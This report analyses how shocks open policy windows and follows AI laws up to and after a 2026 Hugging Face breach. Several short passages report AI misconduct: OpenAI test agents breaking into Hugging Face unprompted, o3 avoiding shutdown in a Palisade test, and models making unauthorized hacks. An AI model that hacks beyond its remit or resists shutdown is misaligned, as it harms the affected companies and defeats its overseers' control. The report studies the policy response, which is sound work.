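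This evidence only partly applies to legislation. An ambassador could declare a disaster within days and immediately release up to $25,000, but a bill has to pass many veto points over months, and by then a competing event like the Olympics has ended. Competing news is most likely to affect early decisions, such as whether a committee chair schedules a hearing on a minor incident. It probably matters much less for a shock that leads the news for weeks.

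A disaster can also help people who want less public scrutiny. The American Economic Association summarizes research showing that natural disasters push politics out of the news, and members of Congress then vote more often as their special-interest donors prefer. Voting returned to normal by the third day. A hurricane could therefore make it briefly easier to weaken an unrelated bill.

### How long attention lasts

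If a policy window depended entirely on news coverage, most windows would close within days. Eisensee and Strömberg found that, of the foreign disasters the networks covered, 85 percent received coverage on only one day. The Pew Research Center described most disasters over three and a half years of American news as "one week wonders." The 2010 Gulf oil spill was an exception and dominated the news from April 20 to July 28.

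Internet searches fade about as fast. Google Trends, the news site Axios and the design firm Schema studied the biggest stories of 2018. Vuelio's *How long does a news story last?* reports that searches for them stayed above normal for a median of seven days. PRSA, an American association of public relations professionals, notes that searches about sudden events rose quickly and fell more slowly.

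*What Googling Trends Tell Us About Public Interest in Earthquakes* examined searches after earthquakes of magnitude 5.5 or more between 2004 and 2016. Searches jumped after large earthquakes and then declined exponentially, falling by the same percentage in each period. Preliminary results suggested that interest lasted longer when more people died.

Exponential decline has a constant half-life, the time in which attention falls by half:

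attention after *t* days = peak × (1/2)^(*t*/*h*)

Here *h* is the half-life in days. With a half-life of one week, about 4 percent of the peak would remain after 32 days, the time Congress took to pass a gun law after the Uvalde shooting. After 153 days, the lower of the two median times for the nine successful responses described earlier, less than a millionth would remain. Real events don't follow the formula for that long, because trials, investigations and anniversaries revive interest.

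*Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (West, Leskovec and Potts, 2021) tracked mentions of 2,362 public figures for a year before and after their deaths. Mentions in the news rose by about 9,400 percent on average and then fell rapidly. The paper defines a "halving time" as the number of days half of the year's extra attention takes to accumulate. This measure would suit AI incidents because it doesn't assume that attention falls at a steady rate.

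Congress keeps discussing a disaster for years. Kahn counted 52 mentions of Three Mile Island in hearings during the 1979–1980 Congress and three during the 1987–1988 Congress. If mentions fell by a constant percentage each year, they halved about every two years. This estimate is rough because it uses only two points, and most of the decline may have come early. *New York Times* coverage of the environmental disasters Kahn studied took about three years to fall to zero.

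| What researchers measured | How long it lasted |
|---|---|
| Network television coverage of foreign disasters | One day for 85% of those covered |
| Google searches for the biggest stories of 2018 | Median of seven days |
| Dominance of the Gulf oil spill in American news | 99 days |
| *New York Times* articles about major environmental disasters | About three years until they reached zero |
| Mentions of Three Mile Island in congressional hearings | Half-life of about two years, if the decline was steady |

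These figures cover different kinds of events, so they can't be combined into a single timeline. They still make it likely that a policy window outlasts the first burst of attention, since even the quickest law in the earlier case histories took a month. A brief burst may lead officials to start work, such as an investigation or committee negotiations, that continues after the public has moved on. Luca and colleagues note that a state legislature usually can't act on a shooting until its next session, yet they found more gun bills in the following year. Long attention doesn't guarantee a law, as the failure of drilling legislation after the Gulf spill shows.

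Opinion can also move sharply after a shock. In polls that Kahn cites, 57 percent of Americans favored building more nuclear plants and 30 percent opposed it a month before the Three Mile Island accident. A month after the accident, the figures were 46 and 45 percent. Because the polls were only about two months apart, they don't show how long the change lasted.

### Why the results differ

The studies measure different stages of policymaking, so they conflict less than they seem to. One official can release disaster relief, one committee chair can hold a hearing, and one legislator can introduce a bill. A law must pass every veto point, and improving a country's preparedness then takes years of money and work. A shock should therefore affect laws less than the agenda. The gun study, which measured both stages in the same states, found a clear increase in bills but no clear overall increase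 in laws.

Voting patterns help explain why relief responds to disasters more than preparedness does. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* that American voters reward the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. They estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevents about $15 of later damage. A president who wants votes therefore has reason to send aid after a flood and little reason to pay for defenses against the next one. Nohrstedt and colleagues' null result is compatible with Eisensee and Strömberg's positive one, because the first study measured preparedness and similar policies while the second measured relief.

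Averages can also hide effects that cancel out. If a shock leads ten states to tighten their laws and ten others to loosen them, the average change in strictness can be zero even though the shock affected twenty states. Luca and colleagues found the effect on loosening because they separated states by party and laws by whether they tightened or loosened restrictions. The study of 85 countries used a single scale, from less progress to more, so it could not detect whether governments had responded to a disaster with the wrong kind of policy.

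The shocks also differ. The database behind the international study includes any natural hazard that killed at least ten people or affected at least a hundred, and most such events never become national controversies. Kahn's five disasters were all famous, and human error contributed to each. A company or agency is easier to blame for a gas leak than for an earthquake, which gives advocates of regulation a clearer argument but also gives industry a reason to organize against them.

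Country differences are harder to assess. The studies of relief, shootings and congressional votes all concern the United States, while the null result covers countries at every level of income. No study here measured the same outcome, such as bills introduced, in many countries, so the American findings might reflect American institutions, or they might appear elsewhere if someone counted bills there.

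Even a count of laws gives very unequal results the same weight. After Love Canal, Congress created the Superfund program to clean up toxic waste, and the government had spent about $30 billion on it by 2000. After Bhopal, Congress required factories to report their toxic emissions, and the office that ran this program received $6.6 million in 2004, less than a thousandth of the Environmental Protection Agency's budget. Each would count as one law in a data set despite this difference in spending, though a cheap reporting rule may still change how companies behave.

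The strongest evidence is that shocks move a subject up the agenda. Evidence that they lead to new laws is weaker and more mixed, and the outcome depends on who holds the majority and what they wanted before the shock.

### What carries over to a technology with few events

The exact estimates don't transfer to AI. Gun policy divided the parties long before the shootings in the sample, and each party had a settled position to act on. Parties with less settled views on AI might respond less predictably. The distinction between agendas and laws is more likely to carry over, because more people have to agree to pass a law than to introduce a bill or hold a hearing. An increase in AI bills or hearings after an incident would therefore be weak evidence that a law is coming.

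Statistics are also unreliable when there are few events. Suppose that a legislature has a 10 percent chance of passing an AI law in an ordinary year, and that a serious incident doubles this to 20 percent for the following year. With only five incidents, there would be a 33 percent chance that none was followed by a law within a year, and observers might conclude that incidents have no effect. If incidents had no effect, there would still be a 41 percent chance that at least one of the five was followed by a law within a year. A researcher would need roughly 200 incidents and 200 comparison periods to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the doubling.

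Researchers could learn more from each incident by studying more frequent outcomes. States introduced more than six gun bills for every gun law they enacted, so a study of AI bills would have more data than a study of AI laws. However, it would show only how incidents affect the legislative agenda, not whether they lead to new laws.

Comparing states is harder for AI than for guns. A mass shooting happens in one state, so other states can serve as a comparison, but a failure of a widely used AI system makes news in every state on the same day. A study designed like the gun study would absorb that shared reaction into its estimate for the year and find no effect. Researchers could instead compare AI bills with bills on unrelated technologies before and after the incident, or use competing news as Eisensee and Strömberg did. The competing-news method would need many incidents and would work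 best for minor ones.

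## AI laws before July 2026: which followed an incident and which did not

Before the Hugging Face breach became public on July 16, 2026, legislatures had passed laws on sexual deepfakes and companion chatbots after particular teenagers were harmed. Three states had also regulated frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, although no disaster had occurred. The table counts days the same way as the earlier table of disasters.

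| Law | Became law | Event credited with it | Days elapsed | Draft before the event? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | June 13, 2024 | Release of ChatGPT, November 30, 2022 (for the rules on general-purpose models) | 561 | Yes, from 2021 |
| New York companion chatbot rules | May 2025 | News stories of harm to users | About 200 from the Setzer lawsuit | Probably, bills from 2024 |
| Take It Down Act (federal) | May 19, 2025 | Deepfakes of students in Aledo, Texas, October 2, 2023 | 595 | Not of this bill |
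| California SB 53 (frontier AI) | September 29, 2025 | None | – | – |
| California SB 243 (chatbots) | October 13, 2025 | Death of Sewell Setzer, lawsuit of October 22, 2024 | 356 | No |
| | | Death of Adam Raine, lawsuit of August 26, 2025 | 48 | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act (frontier AI) | December 19, 2025 | None | – | – |
| Chatbot laws in nine more states | By June 2026 | Deaths of teenagers | About 1½ years from the Setzer lawsuit | Varies |
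| Illinois SB 315 (frontier AI) | July 6, 2026 | None | – | – |

The list is selective and leaves out, for example, Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, which the state later replaced. KQED reported that Governor Gavin Newsom of California had approved more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks by September 2024. The share of rows with an event therefore can't be generalized to AI laws as a whole.

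### Laws with identifiable victims

In October 2023, 14-year-old Elliston Berry learned that a schoolmate had used AI to turn ordinary photos of her into nude images. Within a day, edited photos of nine girls were circulating at her high school. Berry's mother, Anna McAdams, wrote to Senator Ted Cruz's office that December and heard back in April 2024, according to the Texas Tribune's *A Texas teen was the victim of fake AI nudes* (2025). Cruz then sponsored the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people, real or AI-generated, without their consent. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a report.

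The TAKE IT DOWN Act met almost no opposition, yet it took 595 days. The Senate passed it unanimously in the Congress that ended in January 2025, but the House never voted on it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Applauds Presidential Signing of the TAKE IT DOWN Act*. The Senate passed the bill again in February 2025, and the House passed it in April with two votes against.

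The Aledo incident doesn't meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because the public didn't learn of it when it happened. Berry, her mother and Cruz made it nationally known months later, and First Lady Melania Trump took up the cause. Cruz called Berry "the impetus for this bill," but some version might have passed without her. Thirty states already had laws on sexual deepfakes, other victims were campaigning, and Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap endorsed the bill. The law also covers the posting of real intimate photos, a problem older than generative AI.

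Companion chatbots are AI programs that simulate an ongoing friendship or romance. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after becoming attached to one. His death became widely known eight months later, when his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the chatbot's maker, Character.AI. When a lawsuit brings a harm to public attention, the family and its lawyers partly choose when that happens, and so when a policy window might open.

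New York acted first, by putting provisions from two of Senator Kristen Gonzalez's chatbot bills into the state budget, which it has to pass every year. Gonzalez had introduced chatbot bills in the 2024 session, which mostly ended in June, so her drafts probably predated the lawsuit. According to the New York State Senate's *Senator Kristen Gonzalez's Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26 State Budget*, operators must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. They must also remind users at least once a day, and in chats lasting more than three hours, that they aren't talking to a human.

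California's SB 243 shows how hard it is to tell when a shock influenced a bill. Two state senators introduced it in January 2025, after Setzer's death but before that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April after long conversations with ChatGPT about suicide. Garcia testified for the bill at several hearings. For the bill to survive, the Senate had to approve a first version by early June, almost three months before Raine's parents sued OpenAI. In August, Reuters reported on leaked documents showing that Meta let its chatbots flirt with children. Senator Steve Padilla, one of the sponsors, wrote to every member of the legislature about Raine. The Assembly passed the final text 59 to 1 on September 10 and the Senate 33 to 3 the next day, according to *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, from Padilla's office.

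SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that many people initially opposed the bill and that it gained a lot of support after Raine's death. His death could explain the lopsided final votes or the governor's signature, but not why the bill was introduced or how it passed its first chamber.

Other states followed quickly. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws*, counted eleven states with such laws by June 2026. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) gives a total of twelve but names the same eleven. Of the nine states that joined New York and California, four had Republican governors and five had Democratic ones. Gun laws after mass shootings depended heavily on which party held the legislature. Chatbots had not yet divided the parties in that way, although Arizona's Democratic governor vetoed a chatbot bill.

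The nine later laws are weak evidence about how often incidents produce laws. Legislators in different states passed similar texts in response to the same few deaths, so the laws are closer to one independent case than to nine.

### Frontier-safety laws without a disaster

California's first attempt to regulate frontier AI, SB 1047, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and at least $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut down the models they controlled and placed duties on companies that rent out computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), he objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security." He enlisted a group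 of experts to advise the state.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025) took no position on particular bills, but it argued that lawmakers can act on predictions as well as on observed harm. For example, it noted that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause extensive damage. The report also warned that "policy windows do not remain open indefinitely."

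They meant a window that depends more on a technology's age than on public attention, an idea close to Collingridge's dilemma. Their example was the early internet. In 1988 a graduate student released the Morris worm, a self-copying program that compromised 5 to 10 percent of all connected machines within a day. The government prosecuted him, but policymakers did not order structural changes to the network's security, and its flaws became locked in as commercial use grew. The worm was also a well-publicized shock that did not lead to reform. The example is limited evidence that early action works, since the network's designers might have chosen the wrong protections.

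SB 53 was a modest bill when the California Senate passed it on May 28, 2025. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) described it as a whistleblower bill. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, who had also written SB 1047, expanded it that summer. The final law requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, sets up a system for reporting critical safety incidents and protects whistleblowers. Newsom signed it exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025) credits the experts' report and the federal government's failure to act, and does not mention an incident.

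New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on June 12, 2025, but the bill didn't reach Governor Kathy Hochul until December. She proposed replacing its text almost entirely with that of SB 53. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes the compromise:

- Companies have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or a reasonable belief that one has occurred. California allows 15 days and requires a report only once an incident has definitely happened.
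- Developers must describe their safety measures in detail, and a new state office will oversee AI.
- A company's revenue determines whether the law covers it. The sponsors had wanted to use spending on computing power, which would have reached richly funded startups with little revenue.
- The sponsors lost a ban on releasing unsafe models.

The signed law also lacked the mandatory outside audits and extra whistleblower protections that were in the first version of the bill. Hochul signed it on December 19, a week after President Trump issued an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). She signed the agreed amendments the following March.

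Illinois went further than California and New York by requiring yearly independent audits, which both had dropped. The audit duty begins in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, ten days before the Hugging Face breach became public. A predecessor bill on AI safety plans had nearly passed in 2025, according to Assembly Member Alex Bores, who sponsored RAISE. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* traces much of SB 315 to SB 53 and RAISE. Each later state started from California's text and added a requirement, much like the layering that Streeck and Thelen described within a single institution.

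The alarming evidence that supporters of these laws cited came from tests. In *Frontier Model Safety*, a mid-2025 talk, Bores cited an experiment by the research group Palisade in which OpenAI's o3 model avoided being shut down seven times. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House briefly considered having the government review such models before release, but in June it settled for a voluntary program. Mythos may also have helped the Illinois bill in its final weeks, though the bill's main ideas were older.

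### The release of ChatGPT as a shock

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The release had some features of Birkland's focusing events, though it was not a disaster. It was sudden, it suggested greater harm to come, and officials learned of it at the same time as the public.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft regulated AI mainly by use, with strict rules for purposes such as hiring. Regulating by use fits general-purpose models poorly, because the same model can write poems and screen job applicants. The final act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and adopt a copyright policy. Developers of the most powerful ones, presumed to be those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, must also evaluate the models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure the models against attack.

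EU national governments had discussed covering general-purpose AI in the AI Act since 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The position they adopted on December 6, 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, already included a section on it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from a Washington policy institute, says that the EU "scrambled" to adapt the act after ChatGPT. The release probably made the rules on general-purpose AI stricter and more prominent. The Snowden disclosures had a similar effect on the GDPR, which was also in draft at the time.

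Elsewhere the release led mostly to executive action and voluntary pledges, though OpenAI itself called for licensing powerful systems. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report on the training of very large models. Britain hosted an international AI safety summit days later, and both countries set up AI safety institutes to test models. These steps didn't need a legislature, so governments could take them within a year, but they were easy to undo. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office.

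### Was the opening too small?

Leicht (2024) looked back after two years in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* and argued that the window had been "too small for the ambitions thrown at it." SB 1047 had failed, Biden's order was in danger, and the EU act had used up political goodwill. Only Britain's commitments seemed mostly secure. He doubted the campaign had made comprehensive safety legislation by 2028 much more likely.

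Leicht's explanation is that the window opened before AI systems could do the worst things advocates feared, so advocates had to describe future dangers vividly. Some officials came away believing AI-assisted bioweapons were more imminent than the evidence supported, and the advocates lost credibility when later studies found limited current risk. Regulating a future danger also imposes costs immediately but brings no visible benefit for years. The fight over SB 1047 also gave opponents practice in working together.

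He thought advocates should have concentrated on the safety institutes, which faced less opposition and could give trusted advice in the next policy window. His argument assumes that AI risks will grow gradually, with warnings. He conceded that advocates should have pushed harder if they had only one chance.

The laws passed since then support a more favorable view of the same period. The veto of SB 1047 led to the experts' report, which shaped SB 53. New York then took its text from SB 53, and Illinois used it as a model. CSIS traces the computing threshold in most state bills to Biden's order, so part of the order stayed in use after its repeal. Many of the same people worked on several of these efforts. Rishi Bommasani, for instance, was a lead writer of the California report and helped run a group drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

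Both views fit the record because they are based on different measures of success. Leicht was asking about comprehensive laws that could reduce extreme risks. The state laws mostly require companies to write and disclose safety plans, and none contains SB 1047's shutdown requirement. The sequence from SB 1047 to SB 315 is well documented, but it doesn't prove that states would have done nothing if advocates had waited until 2025.

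Britain and the United States both removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes. The Trump administration revoked the executive order but kept the American institute, which by mid-2026 had agreements to test unreleased models from five leading developers.

### What the laws have in common

The laws that followed an incident addressed narrow harms. A parent could describe the harm to a committee, and the remedy was easy to explain, such as removing the image or referring the user to a crisis line. Few legislators wanted to vote against such remedies. The frontier laws had no such witnesses, and they passed partly because they demanded little. Bores described RAISE as what most companies were "already doing." CSIS finds that the most burdensome proposals failed while those close to industry practice became law. An incident may matter most for requirements that companies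 strongly resist, although Illinois passed its audit rule without one.

Most of the laws also grew out of earlier drafts, as Kingdon would expect. The Take It Down Act is the main exception, and its slow path through Congress suggests that starting a draft after the event delays the law.

Nearly all the laws came from states, which usually have fewer veto points than Congress. Bores pointed out that New York enacted 774 laws in 2023 and Congress 27, though this exaggerates the difference because many of New York's laws concern local matters and 2023 was an unusually unproductive year for Congress. The three states with frontier laws each had one party in control of both chambers and the governor's office, and none needed 60 percent of a senate to end debate. The governor was the veto point that mattered in these states. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Hochul used the threat of a veto to rewrite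 RAISE. The one federal law in the table passed the Senate unanimously, so it did not face a filibuster.

These patterns rest on a handful of laws and leave out the AI incidents that led to none. Accounts of what prompted each law are also unreliable because the people who give them have reasons to favor one explanation. A sponsor gains sympathy by naming a victim, and a governor who has vetoed one bill has reason to credit his own experts for the next. Padilla's office called SB 243 the first law of its kind in the nation, but Pluribus News reported that New York had enacted chatbot rules five months earlier.

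Three states enacted frontier AI laws within 280 days without a disaster, which gives a rough baseline for state activity. A fourth state law in late 2026 would therefore be weak evidence that the Hugging Face breach had changed anything. A federal frontier law, or a state law that revived SB 1047's shutdown requirement, would be stronger evidence, because advocates had failed to pass either before the breach.

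## A case report: Congress and the states after the Hugging Face breach

By December 4, 2026, the Hugging Face breach had been public for 141 days and Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI. That isn't unusually slow, since five of the nine successful responses in the earlier table of disasters took longer, or six if the count for Sarbanes-Oxley starts with Enron. But the most promising talks stalled in September, and every unfinished bill will expire when this Congress ends.

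In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems without anyone telling them to. The main political events since then are:

| Date | Days since disclosure | Event |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | 0 | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| July 21 | 5 | OpenAI says its models were responsible |
| July 23 | 7 | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act |
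| July 29 | 13 | Senator Ted Cruz postpones a committee markup of AI bills |
| September 9 | 55 | OpenAI calls for mandatory federal rules |
| September 16 | 62 | The House finishes its last votes before the election |
| September 29 | 75 | Senators say their talks are at a standstill; six chief executives sign a voluntary accord with President Trump |
| November 3 | 110 | Democrats win majorities in both chambers |
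| December 3 | 140 | The last committee chair agrees to add chip-export bills to the defense bill |
| January 3, 2027 | 171 | This Congress ends |

### The bills

At least six proposals were in circulation by mid-September:

- *The FRONTIER Act*, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would require large developers to publish plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent audits. It would also preempt state laws on AI development for three years.
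- *The AI Kill Switch Act*, from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, and the law firm Buchanan puts the penalty for disobeying at up to $20 million a day.
- *The Senate draft*, which Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating, would create a "duty of care," a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against catastrophe. The negotiators also wanted to let the government block the release of unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court, and to stop states from enforcing some of their own laws. These details come from aides and lobbyists quoted in Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, because the senators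 had not released a text.
- *The Hawley–Blumenthal bill*, from a Republican and a Democratic senator, would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers that include loss of control.
- *The Secure AI Development Act*, from the Democratic senator Mark Warner, would make testing mandatory before developers could offer frontier models widely.
- *Senator John Kennedy's bill* would require a kill switch that companies, rather than the government, control.

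The FRONTIER Act was introduced after the breach, but the breach can't explain the bill's main ideas, because a draft released earlier already contained them. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) dates the introduction to July 23. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4, with the same safety plans, outside audits and three-year preemption of state laws. The draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The breach may still have affected when the sponsors filed the bill.

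The breach is a likelier cause of the AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu and Moran introduced two days after OpenAI accepted responsibility. But PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* reports that they also cited an event on June 12, when the Commerce Department issued an export-control order that led Anthropic to take its two most powerful models offline.

### From the first bills to the recess

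Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had planned a markup of AI bills for the summer. On July 29 he postponed it until September because senators could not agree on a bipartisan package. More incidents followed. On August 6 Lieu argued that Congress had to act that year because advanced models were already carrying out unauthorized hacks of other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). By mid-September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents.

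Alarm then grew quickly. In the second week of September, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, announced that he had resigned, partly because people building AI believed it could kill everyone within the decade. Leaders of some of the largest AI companies called for slower development, and AI-related stocks fell worldwide on September 14, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). OpenAI had already asked Congress to pass mandatory safety rules before it adjourned, in a post by its chief global affairs officer, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026).

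The Senate talks seemed close to success for about a day. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. The next morning, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that they were divided over how far it should go. By September 15, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on their own bill instead (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

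That same day, seven House Democrats and three House Republicans signed a letter asking their leaders to take up AI legislation immediately. They described the recent incidents as "warning shots," meaning events short of catastrophe that make a larger danger credible. They also objected that OpenAI took about a week to learn that its models had hacked Hugging Face, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. They released the letter on September 16. Speaker Mike Johnson had canceled the next day's votes, so the House began its election recess a day early.

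The House had very few days to act. The Congressional Record (2026) shows it meeting on July 22 and due back the next morning, shortly before its summer recess. Reuters reported on September 11 that the House would sit for only one more week before the election. If it worked Monday to Thursday in that July week and only from September 14 to 16 in the fall, it had about seven working days between the disclosure and the election recess. Only three of them came after the day members introduced the two bills.

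The Senate was due to stay two weeks longer, but on September 16 *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window before the midterms as "essentially shut." Kennedy planned to ask the Senate to pass his kill switch bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. He told Everett and Gold that passing an AI bill would be impossible before the election, and probably afterward too. By September 29 the Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz talks had stalled. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Cruz said that any markup "would have to be during a lame duck," the session between an election and the start of the next Congress.

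### What the opponents said

Johnson argued that AI companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. Trump called the alarm a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He added that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. Roll Call reported both men's statements in *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

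The June 12 order gives Trump's claim about existing powers some support, since the government did get two models taken offline without a new law. Lieu draws the opposite lesson because he thinks officials had to improvise with a trade rule that wasn't designed for emergencies and offered no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. Both descriptions of the law can be true, since an existing power can be strong enough to stop a model and still be a poor tool for deciding when to do so.

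Johnson objected to a moratorium, but none of the six proposals contained one. Thune, a fellow Republican, told reporters that Congress could guard against the most serious threats without hurting the country's position in the AI race. The dispute among Republicans was therefore partly about whether modest rules would slow American companies at all.

Preemption divided the parties differently. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise wanted federal law to override state rules. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak. The Exxon Valdez spill had weakened the case for preempting state liability laws, but the Hugging Face breach had no comparable effect because it harmed a company rather than a state, and no state was trying to recover damages under a law that Congress might have overridden.

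### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump signed an AI accord with the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. It left room for later regulation but consisted mostly of voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

Kingdon's theory suggests that a voluntary pledge can close a window if people come to think the problem is solved. The accord is unlikely to have caused the Senate talks to stall, because Semafor reported the standstill before dawn on the day of the signing. The prospect of an accord might still have mattered, since Johnson had said two weeks earlier that he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to the White House. The accord didn't end demands for a law. In December, AP found several bills and drafts circulating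 in Congress, with proposals for mandatory incident reporting and continuous independent evaluation of frontier models.

### The year-end defense bill

Supporters of AI safety rules could have tried to attach them to the annual defense authorization, a must-pass bill. By mid-October the House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). In early December negotiators agreed to add three AI-related measures, all concerning exports to China. They restrict sales of advanced chips, require a way to track chips sent abroad, and restrict chipmaking equipment. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* mentions no measure on the safety of frontier models. The negotiators had not yet released the final text, so a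 smaller safety provision could still appear in it.

The chip bills are a useful comparison because they also gained support after a scandal. In late October the *New York Times* reported on links between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed, a customer already accused of helping China obtain restricted chips. Huang resigned on November 12, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump intervened. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the reinstatement added momentum to the push to include chip restrictions in the defense bill. The last committee chair whose consent the bills needed gave it 35 days after the first report.

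| | Frontier safety bills in September | Chip-export bills in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed text | No | Yes, after minimal changes |
| Committee vote | None on the FRONTIER Act | 42–2 for one of the bills, in January |
| House leaders | Johnson favored self-regulation; Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries praised Trahan's work | Both supported adding restrictions |
| The president | Opposed new rules | Supported keeping the most advanced chips from China |
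| Must-pass bill | None | Defense authorization |

The committee vote that Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports* came nine months before the scandal. As Kingdon's theory predicts, a proposal that specialists had already prepared moved quickly once a problem drew attention to it. But the two sets of bills differed in nearly every respect, including the president's position, so the comparison can't show that the proposal moved quickly because it was ready.

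A year earlier, negotiators had removed a similar chip measure from the defense bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, says the company spent $5 million on the effort. In 2026 the chip restrictions survived, after weeks of front-page coverage of Nvidia. This fits Culpepper's argument that business has less power over an issue when the public pays attention to it.

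### California and governments abroad

California had two relevant bills close to passage when the breach occurred. SB 813 creates a process for designating independent organizations that can assess AI risks, and AB 1405 sets registration and independence requirements for AI auditors. On September 9 Lehane said both had passed the legislature and were on their way to Governor Newsom. The state constitution gave him until September 30 to act on such bills, so they became law between 55 and 76 days after the disclosure.

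Both bills must have passed one chamber more than five months before the breach became public. They were introduced in early 2025, and under California's constitution, a bill introduced in the first year of a session dies unless it passes its first chamber by January 31 of the second. The breach might have won them votes in the second chamber or made a veto less likely, as Adam Raine's death might have done for the chatbot law SB 243.

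OpenAI's endorsement came too late to help either bill through the legislature. Lehane wrote that the company had declined to endorse some of the California bills earlier and had changed its mind because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. His post also endorsed two other bills, one on children's use of companion chatbots and one on screening orders for synthetic DNA.

The contrast with Congress is partly due to the calendar. California's legislature was in the last weeks of its session, when it votes on hundreds of bills, while the House was mostly in recess. California also has fewer veto points. The new laws were modest additions to SB 53 and did not revive SB 1047's shutdown requirement, so they are weak evidence of the breach's influence.

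Governments abroad were at different stages of regulating AI when they learned of the breach. The EU already had a law on general-purpose models. The European Commission's power to fine their developers took effect on August 2, 2026, 17 days after the disclosure, but legislators had set that date two years earlier. Britain's government had promised in 2024 to introduce binding rules for the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill when the breach occurred. Australia had decided in December 2025 to rely mainly on existing laws rather than the mandatory guardrails it had been considering. A new law on frontier AI in Britain or Australia would therefore be better evidence of the breach's influence than stricter enforcement in the EU.

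### Polls

Americans were wary of AI before the breach. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50 percent said the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more concerned than excited. In a Gallup survey that spring, 80 percent favored keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. After the breach, in September 2026, an AP-NORC poll found that 64 percent of Americans thought AI had been developing "too fast."

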